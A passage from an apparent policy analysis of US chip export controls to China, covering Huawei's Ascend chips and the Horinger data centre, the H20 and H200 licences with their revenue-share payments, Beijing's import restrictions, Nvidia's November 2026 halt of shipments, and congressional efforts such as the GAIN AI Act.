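On 8-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On 4-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use to run models, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. Huawei sped up its plans in September 2026 and now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, but Somala and Bye still expect it to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

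Huawei looks better on memory speed, which matters most when a model is generating its answers. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, which is slightly faster than the H100 and half as fast as the B300. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would give them equal memory speed per dollar. But Reuters reported a price of 250,000 yuan for the 950DT, or about $35,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. At that price, the B300 offers much more memory speed per dollar.

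To make up for weak chips, Huawei connects more of them. Nvidia's current systems link 72 chips at full speed, and Huawei plans to link 8,192. Distant chips in a system that large have to share connections, so its real speed depends heavily on the software and the task. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the system performs with shared connections.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Ascend chips at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on Horinger's roofs in satellite images, calculated how much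 heat they could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could draw. They assumed that each building was filled with the Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

Satellite images show cooling towers but not chips, so Epoch AI inferred the mix of chips at Horinger from its own sales estimates. Horinger is therefore good evidence of how large Huawei's sites are, but only weak confirmation of how many chips Huawei makes. Huawei is still expanding the site, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that another building, with Ascend 950 chips, will bring its total computing power to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

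### Developers and software

Nvidia's hold on developers comes from CUDA, the software they use to program its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that for at least the next few years Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

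Huang's case is strongest on software. CUDA became good partly because demanding customers kept finding its faults and Nvidia kept fixing them. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese AI companies could do the same for Huawei, and that the controls encourage this by pushing more work onto Ascend chips. Unlike chip factories, software doesn't need lithography machines. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that its difficulties in China were helping competitors gain customers and developers. Nvidia has an interest in making that claim, but public code now supports it.

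On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released software that lets programmers use the same commands on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Huxiu notes that programmers still have to tune and test their models on the new hardware but have less code to rewrite. This makes it easier to switch from Nvidia to Huawei and back. If such tools spread, neither company's software will lock customers in as firmly as Huang fears Huawei's might.

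DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). At half an H100 each, they would roughly match Horinger's present capacity. They would also be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. In October, Huawei was still testing the large systems that use these chips.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* is closer to Huang's view. The company, which hosts downloadable AI models, observes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, and considers a future in which AI development centres on China. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is plausible. If the claim is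 true, Chinese developers have made substantial progress since R2.

### Exports

The last step in Huang's argument, that Huawei takes its technology stack abroad, has the least evidence. On 17 September 2026, *The Straits Times* reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the company had global ambitions and was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Four days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that it had put those plans aside. Xu confirmed that Huawei had no plans for a full overseas expansion for the time being.

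Huawei can't export many chips while it is short of them at home. Selling Nvidia chips to China might free Huawei to export some of its Ascend chips, the opposite of what Huang wants. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that Chinese companies could also use American chips to build data centres around the world that compete with American ones.

The shortage may ease, and Huang is talking about a danger that would take years to develop. But his comparison with 5G is loose, because the United States had no large maker of 5G network equipment to compete with Huawei, while in AI chips it has Nvidia, which produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

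### China's ambitions before the controls

China wanted its own chips well before October 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, and Huawei released CANN in 2018. In 2019 the United States began cutting Huawei off from American technology, which gave the company its own reason to find substitutes.

This shows that the chip controls did not create China's drive for self-sufficiency, but Huang said only that they accelerated it. His 95% figure supports that claim. Nvidia still had almost the whole Chinese market after years of official encouragement of self-sufficiency, and Chinese customers switched in large numbers only after Washington restricted what they could buy. The controls probably sped up the switch, but they also left Chinese AI companies with fewer and worse chips during it.

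### The case against selling

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives more weight to that second effect. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in a policy statement on 27 July 2026, quoted by EconoTimes. He argues that American chips could speed up China's AI development. The two restrictions support each other, because the ban on equipment keeps Huawei short of chips, and during that shortage each Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's total.

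The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because an H200 calculates as fast as an H100, three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year. Actual sales were far below three million.

Objections in Congress are more often about who would use the chips. Elizabeth Warren said at the December hearing that she had not met "a single American" who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States, according to Hendrix. Huang's argument about Huawei doesn't answer this objection, because China's military might still benefit from the chips even if Nvidia's sales did weaken Huawei.

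Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, suggests that both sides may be right about the effects. He wrote in late November, as Washington and American AI companies were trying to stop China from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training its models on the output of American ones. He expects these measures to make Huawei central to Chinese AI, as Huang warns, but also to extend the American lead to nine months, from between three and six. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a few months' lead matters now and how soon Huawei can make enough chips to compete abroad.

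## The licences for the H20 and H200 in China

The Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China in April 2025, allowed sales again in July, and agreed in December to license the much faster H200. Nvidia sold few chips under these licences, largely because the Chinese government discouraged or blocked purchases.

### The H20 stop and its reversal

Nvidia had hoped to avoid any limit on the H20. On 9 April 2025 NPR reported that the White House had dropped a planned restriction on the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. The same day, officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Days later they added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

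The US government's stated reason for requiring a licence was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the chip's two strengths.

Nvidia announced on 15 April that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it had in stock and components it had promised to buy. It booked $4.5 billion, less than expected because it could reuse some of the materials, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The charge did not include lost sales. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales the following quarter.

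Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia said that it was applying for H20 licences and that officials had promised to grant them. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the reversal came just three months after H20 sales to China were stopped.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision to allow H20 sales with Huang's own argument. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". But he also tied the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because Washington was conceding nothing in the trade talks if the sales were good for the United States anyway. If they were a concession, they presumably had some disadvantage for the United States,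 which Lutnick did not identify.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to licensing the H20, saying it was well ahead of what Chinese companies could make themselves. A group of former officials and security specialists warned Lutnick that the chip would speed up China's most advanced AI because it ran trained models so well. Nvidia called the criticism misguided.

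In response to fears that China's military would use the chips, Huang said it would not rely on American technology because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. But Chinese companies face the same risk, and Huang expected them to buy the chips.

### The 15% payment

BIS did not begin issuing the licences until 8 August, two days after Huang met Trump again. Over the following weekend, it became public that in return for the licences, Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump confirmed the payment, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reports, and said he had first asked for 20%.

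Lawyers quickly pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids fees for considering a licence application. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay and that no law stops a company from making a deal. That answer is doubtful when the government can refuse the licence, but a court would only have to rule on it if someone sued. Nvidia had the clearest right to sue but no reason to, because keeping 85% of the revenue was better than getting none.

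The policy objection is that a 15% payment doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and a harmless chip shouldn't need a licence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said the deal signalled that American security principles were negotiable for the right fee. Trump replied that the H20 was "obsolete". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already presenting the arrangement as a model, according to Gordon (2025).

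By the end of August the government had still not published a rule for collecting the money, and there turned out to be hardly any to collect.

### Beijing discourages purchases

On 31 July, about two weeks after the reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. It cited proposals by American lawmakers to make exported chips trackable. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that month that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

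Nvidia told investors in August that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if politics allowed, although it left them out of its official forecast. It sold about $50 million worth, of which the government's 15% share would have been $7.5 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to a transcript reposted by climateerinvest (2025).

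Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2025, the last full quarter before the reversal took effect, but its data-centre revenue still rose 56% from a year before, to $41.1 billion (Fortune, 2025).

### The H200 decision

By autumn 2025 Nvidia wanted permission to sell a chip from its newest generation, Blackwell. It had designed a reduced version for China, the B30A. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump's senior advisers opposed the sale, and Trump did not offer the chip to Xi Jinping, China's president, when the two met in October.

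On 8 December, five days after another meeting with Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25% of the sales. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips there.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings, both set comfortably above the H200:

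| | H20 | H200 | Ceiling in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

The H200 calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20, but its memory bandwidth is only a fifth higher. It is therefore a modest improvement for a company that runs a model for one user at a time, and a much larger one for training. If arithmetic is the only bottleneck, a training run that takes 100 days on H20s takes about 15 days on the same number of H200s. The US government had previously let China buy a chip that was good at running models but poor at training them, and now it offered one that was good at both.

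The rule required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply and that production for China would not take factory capacity away from them. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.

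Testing in the United States also solved a legal problem with the payment, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could have shipped it straight to China. Under the new arrangement, the chips entered the United States first and incurred a 25% tariff there, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. A challenger could still argue that a tariff on chips bound for China is effectively an export tax, but the government's legal position was much stronger than with the H20.

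Several Democratic senators condemned the H200 decision as a threat to national security, and the route through the United States "infuriated China hawks", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). They wanted to keep Chinese AI companies short of computing power, and the H200 was the first chip that could ease the shortage for training since BIS tightened its rule in October 2023. Nvidia replied that sales to vetted commercial customers struck "a thoughtful balance". In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

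The conditions address some of the objections by giving American buyers some protection against shortages and making it harder for a known military buyer to obtain the chips. They do not address the concern that commercial Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models, since that is what the chips are for.

### What reached China

Beijing again held up the sales. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler called the exports "trivial".

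The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began to issue import licences case by case. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). For many chips that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). Chinese officials also wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to run finished models on Chinese chips. That policy kept Huawei's market largely intact while the H200 filled the gap left by Huawei's chips.

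In November two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also shows that Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. By late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

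The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At roughly $35,000 per chip, based on the server price a year earlier, that would buy about 70,000 H200s. This fits with several companies receiving 10,000 each, but 600,000 chips would have cost about $21 billion. Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before mid-July. Either the stockpile is much smaller than Reuters' sources believed, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales to China.

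If the figure is right, Beijing was leaving a lot of computing power unused during a shortage. The stockpile would have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026.

### The halt of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November, and Kress became interim chief executive. On 17 November she told investors, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." Washington's approvals were still in place. Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent.

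The loss to Nvidia was small, since the $2.4 billion was 2% of the quarter's reported revenue of $115.8 billion. In April 2025, the H20 had brought in a tenth of revenue. Nvidia's August forecast for the quarter had already assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

Domestic politics probably contributed to the halt. On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, who chairs the board, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop if hundreds of thousands of chips really were stuck in Hong Kong, since sending more would have made little sense.

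Shipments did not resume after Huang's return on 23 November. Two days later, AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) still described them as stopped, and Huang did not mention resuming them in his written testimony of 3 December. As of 5 December, Nvidia had announced no change. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department also put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the ten approved H200 buyers, on its trade blacklist.

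The halt covers only licensed Hopper products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than fourteen times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales. If Beijing lets the cards in, Nvidia's revenue from them in China could far exceed what it ever made there from the H200.

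### The GAIN AI Act and Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to limit such sales by law, so that the president could not simply license them. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act, proposed by the Republican Jim Banks, to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required a company to certify that no American customer was waiting for an advanced chip before exporting it to China or another country of concern.

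Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve "a problem that does not exist". In early December Huang told reporters at the Capitol that the bill would do even more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule. That is hard to believe, since the Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to about 120 countries and the bill mainly concerned exports to adversaries. Anthropic supported the bill, and so did Microsoft, which had sided with Nvidia against the Diffusion Rule. As a large buyer of scarce chips, Microsoft stood to move ahead of foreign customers in the queue.

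Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill within days of Trump's H200 announcement. This was a clear victory for Nvidia, though not a complete one, because BIS's January rule required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply. But BIS can relax that rule whenever the administration wishes, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act.

Huang's reinstatement revived the effort in Congress to tighten chip controls. Lawmakers called for the Chip Security Act, a bill with location checks for exported chips, and the Republican senator Pete Ricketts said that Huang's return "doesn't absolve Nvidia", according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter controls in the new defence bill, and *The Washington Sun* reported that lawmakers wanted Trump's approval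 before acting. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration once his party takes control of Congress in January 2027.

### Nvidia's influence and Beijing's veto

Huang had exceptional access to Trump, and the timing of US decisions suggests that it helped him. The decisions of July, August and December 2025 each came within five days of a meeting between the two men. AsiaOne's report on the halt describes the January rule as the result of months of lobbying by Huang. But the July decision was also part of a trade deal, and the H200 decision followed Trump's summit with Xi. The April dinner and the refusal to allow the B30A show that access alone was not enough. Huang seems to have won when his request was also useful to Trump in his dealings with China.

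Democrats suspect that personal profit was a motive for the licences. At the December 2026 hearing, Warren spoke of Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" who would profit from the sales, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Trump owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review cited by China Money Network. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and that neither he nor his family can direct them. The holding is a conflict of interest, but no public evidence shows that it changed a licensing decision.

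Nvidia had much less influence in Beijing. Huang praised Chinese companies, including Huawei, and visited China often, but regulators there discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of its return and allowed imports of the H200 only in small batches. The American licences allowed the ten approved companies to buy up to a million H200s, but in July 2026 *The Information* reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000.
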